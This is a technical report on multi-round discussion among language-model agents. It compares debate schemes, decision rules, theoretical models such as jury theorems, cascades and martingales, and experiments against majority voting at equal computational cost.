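# Multi-round discussion among language model agents: when it improves their joint answers and when it degrades them

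## How language models discuss a question

A language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it. In a multi-agent discussion, several running copies of such a program, called agents, produce one joint answer. Each agent has its own instructions and its own turn to write. It answers the same question as the others, reads what they wrote, and revises its own answer, usually over two or three rounds. In each round, every agent writes once. Most papers call this procedure "multi-agent debate", even when the agents have no instructions to oppose one another.

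Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, found 141 studies of multi-agent debate, with 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, though their search ended in July 2025. They counted a system only if two or more agents work on the same task and can argue against each other over several rounds. This excludes a single model reflecting on its own work and the common arrangement in which each agent does a different part of a job and hands it on.

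### Three agents and one sum

Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, have two rounds to work out 6 + 4 × 5 − 3. The right answer is 23, because multiplication comes first, but working strictly from left to right gives 47. As is standard, a small controlling script collects what each agent writes and pastes it into the text that the other agents receive. An agent has no access to the discussion beyond what the script has pasted.

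In *simultaneous discussion* all agents write at once, each having read the answers of the previous round. In round one there are no such answers, so every agent receives the bare question: "What is 6 + 4 × 5 − 3? State your answer at the end." Say that A goes from left to right and writes 47, while B and C multiply first and write 23. The script waits for all three, and then sends A this text for round two:

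> What is 6 + 4 × 5 − 3? State your answer at the end. Your earlier answer: 6 + 4 = 10, 10 × 5 = 50, 50 − 3 = 47. Answers from other agents: (1) 4 × 5 = 20, 6 + 20 = 26, 26 − 3 = 23. (2) Multiplication goes first, so 6 + 20 − 3 = 23. Use these answers as advice and give an updated answer.

B and C receive the same text, each with its own answer in the first slot and the other two agents' answers in the remaining slots. If A now corrects the mistake, all three agents answer 23.

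In *sequential discussion*, the agents write one after another, and each reads everything written before its turn. A again starts with only the question and writes 47. B's first prompt also includes A's working, and C's includes both A's and B's. In the table, A1 is what A wrote in round one, A2 is what it wrote in round two, and so on.

| Turn | Simultaneous: the agent receives | Sequential: the agent receives |
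|---|---|---|
| Round 1, A | question | question |
| Round 1, B | question | question, A1 |
| Round 1, C | question | question, A1, B1 |
| Round 2, A | question, A1, B1, C1 | question, A1, B1, C1 |
| Round 2, B | question, A1, B1, C1 | question, A1, B1, C1, A2 |
| Round 2, C | question, A1, B1, C1 | question, A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 |

Simultaneous discussion starts from three independent attempts, while sequential discussion starts from one. In sequential discussion, B may correct A's mistake, and C then reads the correction before writing anything. But B may also accept A's wrong answer, 47, in which case C sees two agents agreeing on it.

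Order still plays a part in the simultaneous form, because the script has to paste the other agents' answers in some sequence. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that the best-known implementation uses the same sequence in every round. They count only the rounds of exchange, so their "one debate round" is two rounds in this report.

Of the 151 set-ups that Motger and colleagues extracted from their studies, 47.0% were simultaneous, 42.4% sequential and 8.0% a mixture. In nearly three quarters of the set-ups, every agent's messages reach every other agent. The rest restrict who reads whom. In a chain, for instance, each agent passes its text only to the next, and a ring also links the last agent back to the first. The sequential scheme in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (2025) resembles a chain because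 each agent improves the previous agent's version.

### ChatEval's three schemes

The usual names for these arrangements come from *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its agents are referees who decide which of two chatbots' replies to a question is better. Each has a role, such as critic, psychologist or news author. The referees share a prompt with a slot for the chat history, and the arrangements differ in how that slot is filled.

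Under *one-by-one*, a form of sequential discussion, the referees write in a set order, and each sees what the others have written so far. Under *simultaneous-talk*, all of them write from the same history, and the script copies the new messages to everyone only at the end of the round. *Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer* adds another model that condenses the messages after each round, and the referees receive its summary instead of the messages. Summaries keep the text short when there are many agents, but they can lose information, as Motger and colleagues warn. Only about a tenth of the set-ups in their survey use summaries.

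With three referees and two rounds, one-by-one matched the human verdict in 60% of cases, and each of the other schemes did so in 55%. A single referee matched it in 53.8%. The test had only 80 questions, so one-by-one was ahead of each of the other schemes by four questions, and each of those was ahead of the single referee by one. These differences are too small to rank the schemes. A side experiment may be more informative. When Chan and colleagues gave two referees the same role description, accuracy fell back to 53.8%, the same as the single referee's.

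### From several answers to one

When the discussion ends, each agent has an answer, and a decision rule determines how the script turns these into a single one. Suppose the final answers are 23, 23 and 47. A majority vote returns 23, while a unanimity rule sends the agents into another round. A judge, a separate agent that reads the discussion and chooses an answer, could pick either number, including the wrong one. Averaging would give 31, which is wrong and which no agent proposed, but it is sensible for scores, and Chan and colleagues use it to combine those their referee agents give. In some systems, one agent instead writes a final text from everyone's contributions, which suits essays better than arithmetic.

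In the survey by Motger and colleagues, only 97 set-ups have an explicit rule for reaching a joint answer. Of these, 46.4% use a majority vote, 20.6% require consensus and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, draw finer distinctions. They separate rules under which agents choose among rival answers from rules under which agents keep talking until enough of them accept the same one. The voting rules are these:

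- *simple voting*: each agent has one vote;
- *ranked voting*: each agent orders the answers from best to worst, and the answer with the consistently highest rank wins;
- *approval voting*: each agent may vote for as many answers as it likes;
- *cumulative voting*: each agent divides up to 25 points among the answers.

If a vote is tied, the agents hold another round and vote again. For consensus, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion ends when enough agents agree: more than 50% for majority consensus, more than 66% for supermajority consensus, and all of them for unanimity.

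Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, writes that he cannot always tell whether two papers mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting", and he uses "consensus" only for cases in which nobody disagrees. He also notes that almost every system stops after a fixed number of rounds, which prevents endless argument but requires a fallback. In the group discussion of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), described in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, the fallback for a tied vote is an extra agent, the secretary, which reads one explanation for each remaining answer and decides.

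### What discussion has to beat

Three agents answering over two rounds produce six answers, and they work from longer texts when writing the last three. A gain over a single answer, the simplest baseline, is therefore weak evidence that discussion helps, because the extra computation might have produced the same gain without any exchange between agents.

In *self-correction*, one agent works without others, rereading, criticising and revising its own answer over several rounds. In *majority vote over independent answers*, the script asks the question several times and returns the most common reply, without any agent reading another's answer. Researchers call this self-consistency when one model gives all the replies. An equal-compute comparison allows discussion and the method it is compared with the same amount of computation.

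In the simultaneous version of the example, a vote after round one already gives 23 with half as many answers, and round two only changes A's answer to match. Discussion is worth the extra computation only when reading one another's answers improves the outcome, as when B alone has the right answer and persuades the other two. But reading the others' answers can also lead B to abandon the right answer.

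### Two papers from May 2023

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the now standard form of simultaneous discussion. Every agent was a copy of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and in the main experiments none was given a special role or told to disagree. The agents first answered alone. A script then sent each agent the others' answers with a request to update its own. The agents nearly always agreed by the end, and Motger and colleagues list the system among those that choose the final answer by majority vote. Most experiments used three agents and two rounds. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

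| Task | Single answer | Self-correction | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |

Discussion leads voting by a wide margin in arithmetic, but by four points on the school problems, where each figure has a margin of error of more than three points. Du and colleagues left voting out of the last two rows, saying that free-form answers are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but the exam questions ask for a single letter, so the votes are easy to count.

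Discussion can produce a correct answer that none of the models gave at first, which a vote among those answers cannot do. In one problem, someone is downloading a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute. After 40% of the file, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and the download has to begin again. Asked for the total time, ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard 100, both wrong. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT correctly added the 40 minutes of lost downloading, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file to get 160. On 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two together 17.

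The same paper includes discussions that went wrong. In one, about the hourly output of a fifth worker in a toy factory, an agent reached the right answer, 18, in round two. In round three the other agent wrongly divided by five, and both finished with 3.6. Du and colleagues acknowledged that agents could settle on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it. They found the agents rather agreeable, and found that a prompt presenting the other answers only as "additional advice" led to longer discussions and better final answers.

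The paper became influential for its claim that more agents and more rounds both help. With two rounds, accuracy in arithmetic rose with every increase in the number of agents. With three agents, it rose with the number of rounds up to about four and then levelled off. The results for five or more agents do not isolate the effect of group size, because the combined answers became too long for the model and the researchers had ChatGPT summarise them first. In a separate test, summarising by itself raised accuracy. Later tests have also cast doubt on the broader claim. In one, by Wang and colleagues, a single agent with a worked example in its prompt did about as well as the best discussions.

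In the same month, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) turned to discussion in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* because they saw a problem with self-correction. They argued that once a lone model is confident of an answer, further reflection brings no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong, and they called this "Degeneration-of-Thought". One of their puzzles asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4, because the trip around the large circle adds one turn to the 3 suggested by the ratio of the radii. When the model reflected on its answer of 3, it checked its formula, judged it correct and kept the answer.

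Their remedy was a debate in which one debater proposes an answer and another, instructed to disagree, replies. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution. If three rounds pass without one, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. On 200 similarly misleading questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-correction, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% alone.

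Liang and colleagues have stronger evidence that debate improves accuracy than that lock-in occurs. To show lock-in, they compared how often a reflecting model contradicted itself with how often two debaters contradicted each other. The debaters disagreed far more often, but one of them had been told to disagree. The results on adding debaters and rounds also conflicted with those of Du and colleagues. Going from two debaters to four lowered human ratings of translations from 3.69 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and forcing every discussion past its first round made the translations worse. Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, and they matter here for the designs and questions they introduced.

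Multi-round discussion differs from the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which AI systems argue before a human judge so that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Accuracy, variety and detail

Researchers have mostly studied whether discussion improves *accuracy*, the share of final answers that match a known correct one. *Variety* is how much answers differ, either between agents within one discussion or between the final answers from repeated runs of the same discussion. *Detail* is how much of the information the agents started with appears in the final text.

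A gain in one can hide a loss in another, as the biographies in the table above show. Over successive rounds, the agents tended to leave out facts on which they disagreed. Du and colleagues scored each biography by having ChatGPT compare it with a list of reference facts and answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each fact, then ignoring the "uncertain" answers. An omitted fact would presumably be marked "uncertain" and so not lower the score. The rise from 66.0% to 73.8% could therefore come from agents correcting their errors or from agents including fewer facts.

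## What mathematical models predict

A mathematical model of discussion replaces the agents with simple rules for forming and changing an answer, so we can calculate how often the group ends up right. The theories of voting and information cascades are older than language models. More recently, researchers have built models specifically for agents that exchange answers over several rounds.

### Independent votes

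The Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. Each voter is right with the same probability, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Suppose that there are five voters, each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

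10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The coefficients 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five voters are right. As more voters are added, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. But if each voter is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.317, and the probability approaches 0 as voters are added. If four of the five voters copy the first, the majority is right only when the first voter is, which has probability 0.6.

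With more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right answer even when most voters are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. Suppose each of five agents gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. The right answer then wins the vote with probability 0.509, if a random draw settles ties. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the right answer's chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows, as long as it is the most likely answer. Their guarantee is weak for small groups. In this example it applies only above 100 agents, and the guaranteed probability reaches 0.99 at about 1,000.

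Independence is the harder assumption to meet, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each agent answers two-option questions and is right with probability 0.9 on the easy half of a test and 0.3 on the hard half. Its average accuracy is still 0.6. A majority vote of five agents gets 99.1% of the easy questions right but only 16.3% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.7%, slightly worse than a single agent.

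*Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) argues that training on similar text makes the errors of different models strongly correlated too, so that majorities suppress correct minorities. In discussions among three different models, the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where the agents disagreed. That figure alone is not evidence of correlated errors, because three independent agents that were each right 75% of the time on two-option questions would produce the same proportion.

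### Information cascades

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how people choose one after another, much as agents do in sequential discussion. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip, with all tips equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels the tip that the first choice revealed, which leaves only the 51% chance in favour of A, so this person also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. The same is true for everyone after them, so all 100 people end up at A.

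This is an information cascade: each person ignores their own evidence because the earlier choices outweigh it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often cascades go wrong. In their simplest model, people choose in turn between two options, X and Y, which are equally likely to be right. Each has private evidence that points to the right option with probability 0.6, independently of everyone else's. They see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and they toss a coin when the evidence balances. The reasoning then runs as follows:

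1. A follows A's own evidence.
2. B infers A's evidence from A's choice. If B's evidence agrees, B chooses the same option. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel and B tosses a coin.
3. Suppose that A and B both chose X, but C's evidence points to Y. If X is right, A and B both choose it with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48. If Y is right, they both choose X with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28. C's evidence points to Y with probability 0.4 if X is right and 0.6 if Y is right. C therefore compares 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 with 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168. X is still the better bet, with a probability of 0.533, so C chooses X.
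4. D knows that C would have chosen X with either kind of evidence. D therefore learns nothing from C's choice and does the same calculation as C, as does everyone after D.

If A and B choose differently, their evidence cancels and C is in the same position as A was. Each pair of choices starts a right cascade with probability 0.48, a wrong one with probability 0.28, and none with probability 0.24. The eventual cascade is therefore right with probability 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.632. Adding more people does not raise this figure, which is below the 0.683 that five independent voters achieve. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is below one in a thousand.

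A slightly better first speaker can make the group worse. If A's evidence is right with probability 0.61 and everyone else's with probability 0.6, B follows A when their evidence conflicts instead of tossing a coin, and everyone else follows A too. The group is then right with probability 0.61 instead of 0.632. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this kind of influence (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, 2021). Banerjee shows that a group can do better if its first few members can't see one another's choices, which is true of every agent in the first round of a simultaneous discussion.

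Cascades are also fragile: a small amount of new public evidence can overturn one, because it rests on the evidence of only a couple of people, even if thousands have since joined it. In one calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, private evidence is right 75% of the time, and the cascade in progress at the thousandth person has a 0.81 probability of being right. Publicly releasing an average of ten more pieces of evidence along the way raises that probability to 0.98.

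Unlike these people, language model agents pass on their reasons as well as their choices. When B reads A's working for 6 + 4 × 5 − 3, B can see that A added before multiplying. In the 1992 model, people who can see all the earlier evidence eventually settle on the right option, because their shared evidence keeps growing. Sharing reasons might therefore prevent cascades. But an agent that has already accepted 47 can write a new argument for 47 that adds no independent evidence. Copies of one model may also have little private evidence to share, since they differ only through random variation in what they write.

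Agents also may not weigh evidence as rational people would. An agent might follow a majority even when the calculation above favours its own answer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) distinguishes conformity from cascades. Experimenters can measure how easily an agent conforms by showing it an invented majority, but a cascade needs a feedback loop in which the agents' own answers influence later ones. Whether the group then corrects itself depends on how strongly agents respond to others compared with their own judgement.

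### Discussion as a fair game

Choi and colleagues model simultaneous discussion by representing each agent's belief as a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading the answers from the previous round, including its own, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities, and adding the counts is the standard Bayesian update.

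One can picture the belief as an urn of balls. Say that three identical agents each have an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. They all answer, read one another's answers and add three balls accordingly:

| Right answers in the round | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 9/13 = 0.692 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 8/13 = 0.615 |
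| 1 | 0.288 | 7/13 = 0.538 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 6/13 = 0.462 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6, the starting value. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. One example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but has no expected gain or loss in any round. Some discussions change more answers from wrong to right, and others change more from right to wrong, but the two kinds of change balance on average over many discussions.

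The proof requires that each agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. So does an agent that reads only its own earlier answers, so the model predicts that self-correction also neither helps nor hurts on average. The condition can fail when agents have different beliefs or are connected in a line or a ring. Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the gain in accuracy comes from voting.

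That conclusion goes a little beyond the theorem, which is about the average agent, not the final vote. In the urn example, the average agent stays equally accurate, but the probability that a vote of three is right falls from 0.648 before the exchange to 0.646 after it. The vote gets slightly worse because chance variation in the first answers now affects all three agents.

The result also depends on agents counting answers without judging them. Suppose instead that a right answer is more convincing and adds two balls, while a wrong one still adds one. The expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.644 in a single exchange. If wrong answers add two balls and right ones add one, it falls to 0.555. Several later papers look for ways to produce the upward drift:

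- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds confidence scores. If agents are more confident when they are right, and others give confident answers more weight, expected correctness rises with each round. More varied first answers help differently, by making it likelier that the group starts with a right answer.
- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique, in which an agent judges the discussion for itself. If training makes these critiques favour the truth, expected correctness again rises.
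- *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets the martingale result beside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, who assume that agents infer an underlying idea from the answers they read. In that theorem, expected correctness in the next round is higher if one of the current answers strongly fits the right idea than if none does, and discussion can beat a vote.

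These results are compatible with the martingale theorem because they rest on different assumptions. Each shows what would follow if agents could tell good answers from bad ones, but only experiments can establish whether they can.

Choi and colleagues also tested five copies of a small open model at a time on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. The table gives average accuracy in percent. An exchange is a round in which agents read one another's answers. They don't do this in the first round, so two exchanges mean three rounds in all.

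| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no exchange | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Discussion, two exchanges | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Discussion, three exchanges | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Discussion, five exchanges | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting did better with far less computation, using five answers compared with 15 for two exchanges of discussion. But for Qwen, the whole lead over two exchanges comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. Without them, the averages are 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for discussion. For Llama, voting stays ahead by about two and a half points. With three copies of GPT-4, voting was ahead by one point on arithmetic, and discussion was ahead by less than one point on common-sense questions.

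Whether voting or discussion scores higher can depend on how a script extracts the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues told Qwen agents to put their final answers to school maths problems in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and discussion 88.7%. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, voting scored 67.0% and discussion 75.3%. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from discussion making answers easier to extract.

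The evidence for the martingale is weaker than the evidence for the advantage of voting. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as "essentially flat" across rounds. Qwen's average was 80.2% in both round one and round five on medicine, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on logic. The series also omits the agents' independent answers, which the paper's notation numbers as round zero. On arithmetic, Qwen averaged 81.4% as a single agent and 54.0% in round one, so the largest departure from the theory may have come with the first exchange.

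*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a vote among three answers from Llama 3.1 8B with a discussion between two agents, after which a moderator decided the answer. On 300 questions that require combining several facts, discussion corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and turned 37 of its right answers wrong. On school maths, the same model scored 83.3% with voting and 60.7% with discussion. A martingale would fit the near balance on the first task but not the heavy loss on school maths.

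Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was right, to measure how much discussion could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. After five exchanges, Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 71% to 82.9%, well above voting. This is an upper limit, since a real system has no answer key. The researchers then replaced the key with the previous round's majority answer. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched it, and in another, they adopted it 30% of the time. After two exchanges, both versions averaged about 76%, better than ordinary discussion but slightly below voting.

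### Shared misconceptions

In the urn model, agents only count answers. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that an agent looks for the idea behind the answers, which they call a latent concept. For an arithmetic question, the concept might be "multiplication comes first". An agent judges how likely each concept is and then writes an answer that expresses one. The probability of a concept, given the question and the n answers from the previous round, is proportional to

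P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(answer 1 | concept) × … × P(answer n | concept)

The first two factors represent what the agent would think alone, and the rest represent the influence of the other agents. An important assumption is that once an agent has settled on a concept, its answer depends only on that concept and its own training, not on the wording of the question or of the other agents' answers.

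Repetition has a strong effect because the factors multiply. Suppose an agent working alone considers the right concept three times as likely as a wrong one, and each answer it reads is twice as likely under the wrong concept. One such answer reduces the odds in favour of the right concept from 3 to 1.5, and a second reduces them to 0.75, so the agent prefers the wrong concept. After five such answers, its probability for the right concept is below 0.09. The agent in this model counts every repetition as new evidence, whereas a rational follower in the cascade model would give no weight to an answer that someone had obviously copied.

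Estornell and Liu derive three consequences. The chance that another round changes the favoured concept of a group of identical models approaches zero as the group grows. If more and more of the answers express the same concept, that concept eventually determines what an agent writes next, regardless of the question and the other answers. Expected final accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception, defined as a wrong concept that, to the model, fits more than half of the relevant questions better than the right one does. In their example, the models connect the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia but confuse that state with Virginia, and all give the same wrong answer. Adding agents with the same confusion would reinforce it.

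The first two results describe what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, so they do not establish how strong the effect is among three or six agents. Estornell and Liu therefore gave models 11 prepared answers and varied how many supported a chosen target answer. The models repeated the target answer more often when more of the prepared answers supported it.

They propose three interventions between rounds. *Quality pruning* keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question. *Diversity pruning* keeps the answers that differ most from one another, so that a repeated mistake takes up less of what the agents read. In *misconception refutation*, a model lists the errors in an answer and corrects them with as few changes as possible. Code can't measure the concepts directly, so the two pruning methods compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the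 meaning of a text. This works badly for arithmetic because the embeddings of any two calculations are similar.

With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, combining all three interventions raised accuracy from 74% under ordinary discussion to 79% on school-level exam questions, and from 63% to 69% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The interventions were less reliable when used alone. Diversity pruning alone reduced the accuracy of Mistral, a small open model, on the exam questions from 65% to 58%. Quality pruning alone also made several results worse, although according to one of the theorems it always raises the chance of a right answer. The proof assumes that answers closer to the question are more often right. On arithmetic, refutation alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 88% to 92%, and all three interventions together raised it to 93%, which suggests that correcting errors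 mattered more there than choosing what agents read. Estornell and Liu compared their method with a single model and with ordinary discussion, but not with a majority vote, and refutation requires extra calls to the model for each answer. Their experiments therefore do not show that the interventions are the best use of that computation.

### Hypotheses for the experiments

Taken together, the models suggest several hypotheses:

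- *Discussion beats voting mainly where agents recognise a right answer more reliably than they produce one.* A calculation that others can check should be a favourable case, and a fact that an agent either knows or does not know an unfavourable one.
- *Extra agents help when their errors differ.* When most agents share a mistake, larger groups should be more firmly wrong, with or without discussion.
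- *Extra rounds increase agreement more dependably than accuracy.* Agents that read the same answers grow more alike even if their average accuracy stays the same, so unanimity after several rounds is weaker evidence than unanimity among independent answers.
- *In sequential discussion, early answers have a disproportionate effect.* Experiments that change the speaking order can measure this, and independent first answers should reduce it. Early chance differences could also lead repeated runs of the same discussion to different conclusions.

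The models differ on how easily a group can recover from a mistake. In a cascade, one new piece of evidence can be enough to overturn a mistaken consensus, because everyone knows the consensus rests on little evidence. If agents treat each repetition as fresh evidence, as Estornell and Liu assume, each agent that joins a consensus makes it harder to overturn. None of the models represents how much detail an answer contains, so they don't predict fact loss.

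## Comparisons with voting and self-correction at equal cost

A discussion takes more computation than its number of answers suggests, because the agents also read one another's messages. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They use computation to read tokens as well as to write them, so a fair comparison has to count both.

### The cost of reading

Take a sequential discussion with n agents and T rounds, in which every message is m tokens long. There are nT messages. The writer of the first message reads no earlier ones, the writer of the second reads one, and the writer of the last reads nT − 1. In total, the agents read this many tokens:

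m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (nT − 1)) = m × nT(nT − 1) / 2

With three rounds and 200-token messages, four agents read 13,200 tokens and eight read 55,200. Doubling the group doubles the writing but more than quadruples the reading. Simultaneous discussion requires less reading if each agent reads only the previous round's answers, including its own. For n agents, T rounds and m-token messages, the total read is then m × n²(T − 1) tokens.

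| Method | Tokens written | Tokens of earlier messages read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, four agents | 2,400 | 13,200 |
| Simultaneous, four agents | 2,400 | 6,400 |
| Vote over 12 answers | 2,400 | 0 |
| Sequential, eight agents | 4,800 | 55,200 |
| Simultaneous, eight agents | 4,800 | 25,600 |
| Vote over 24 answers | 4,800 | 0 |

The table leaves out the question itself, which the model reads once for every answer under all three methods.

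The meaning of "equal cost" therefore depends on how reading is priced. If only written tokens count, a vote over 12 answers matches the four-agent discussions. The sequential discussion reads and writes 15,600 tokens in total, enough for a vote over 78 answers if reading costs as much as writing. Reading is usually cheaper, and at a fifth of the price of writing, the same money would buy about 25 answers. An experiment that gives voting and discussion the same number of answers therefore favors discussion.

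In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared three rounds of simultaneous discussion among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers. Both methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but discussion used 3.4 times as many in total, including tokens read, and took 1.6 times as long. The agents kept the transcript of earlier rounds, so in each discussion they wrote nine messages and read 27. If the questions had no length, discussion would therefore use four times as many tokens as the vote, which is close to the measured figure.

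### Discussion against voting

Early comparisons did not give each method the same amount of computation, and discussion often used more. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 on common sense, school maths and logic questions. A single agent with a worked example in its prompt averaged 75.6%. The best discussion, with the same example and six agents over up to three rounds, averaged 74.5%. Without the example, the single agent averaged 67.4% and a discussion among three agents averaged 71.7%. Discussion partly made up for the missing example, but adding the example raised accuracy more and took less computation.

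Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five discussion methods on nine sets of questions. The methods did not consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even when they used more computation. The full paper, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), covers four models, allows about six model calls per question and also compares the methods with voting. In AgentVerse, one of the more elaborate methods, an agent first decides what kinds of expert the question needs, and then a solver debates with three critics.

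A larger test gave slightly better results for discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over five answers with the standard simultaneous discussion, in which three agents each answer in two rounds, for six answers in total. It also tested Liang and colleagues' debate with assigned opposition. The test drew up to 500 questions from each of seven text datasets and used a separate model to grade the answers, which should reduce errors in extracting them. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

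| Model | Single answer | Vote over five | Discussion | Debate with assigned opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Discussion beat voting on four of the five models, but by an average of only 0.6 points. It also used one more answer than voting, in addition to the extra reading. Assigned opposition did worse than a single answer on every model. On competition maths, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 75.0% to 40.6%.

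Li and colleagues conclude that discussion helps more with reasoning than with knowledge, but they base this on comparisons with a single answer. The pattern is different when discussion is compared with voting. Averaged over the five models, discussion scored 2.3 points higher than voting on medical exam questions and 2.1 higher on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many subjects. It scored 0.3 points lower on competition maths and 2.2 lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Llama, discussion raised accuracy in competition maths from 48.4% to 55.8%, but voting raised it to 56.8%.

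This fits poorly with the hypothesis that discussion works best on calculations that agents can check. Perhaps voting already removes most random calculation errors, leaving little for discussion to correct.

Ferreira and colleagues allowed each method nine answers. They tested 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each model answered 100 questions per task. The figures are again average percentages of correct answers.

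| Task | Single answer | Discussion, three agents and three rounds | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Discussion scores four points higher than a single answer, but no higher than a vote. Voting does better on common-sense questions, and this is the only difference between the two methods that is too large to attribute to chance.

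Yet discussion did improve the agents' own answers. Across agents and questions, answers changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, a better result than the fair-game model predicts. Discussion still has no advantage over the vote, because the vote has six more independent answers. In the urn example, a vote of three before any exchange is right with probability 0.648, and a vote of nine with probability 0.733. To match the larger vote, three agents have to make up the difference by reading one another's answers. The real difference is smaller because copies of one model make correlated errors.

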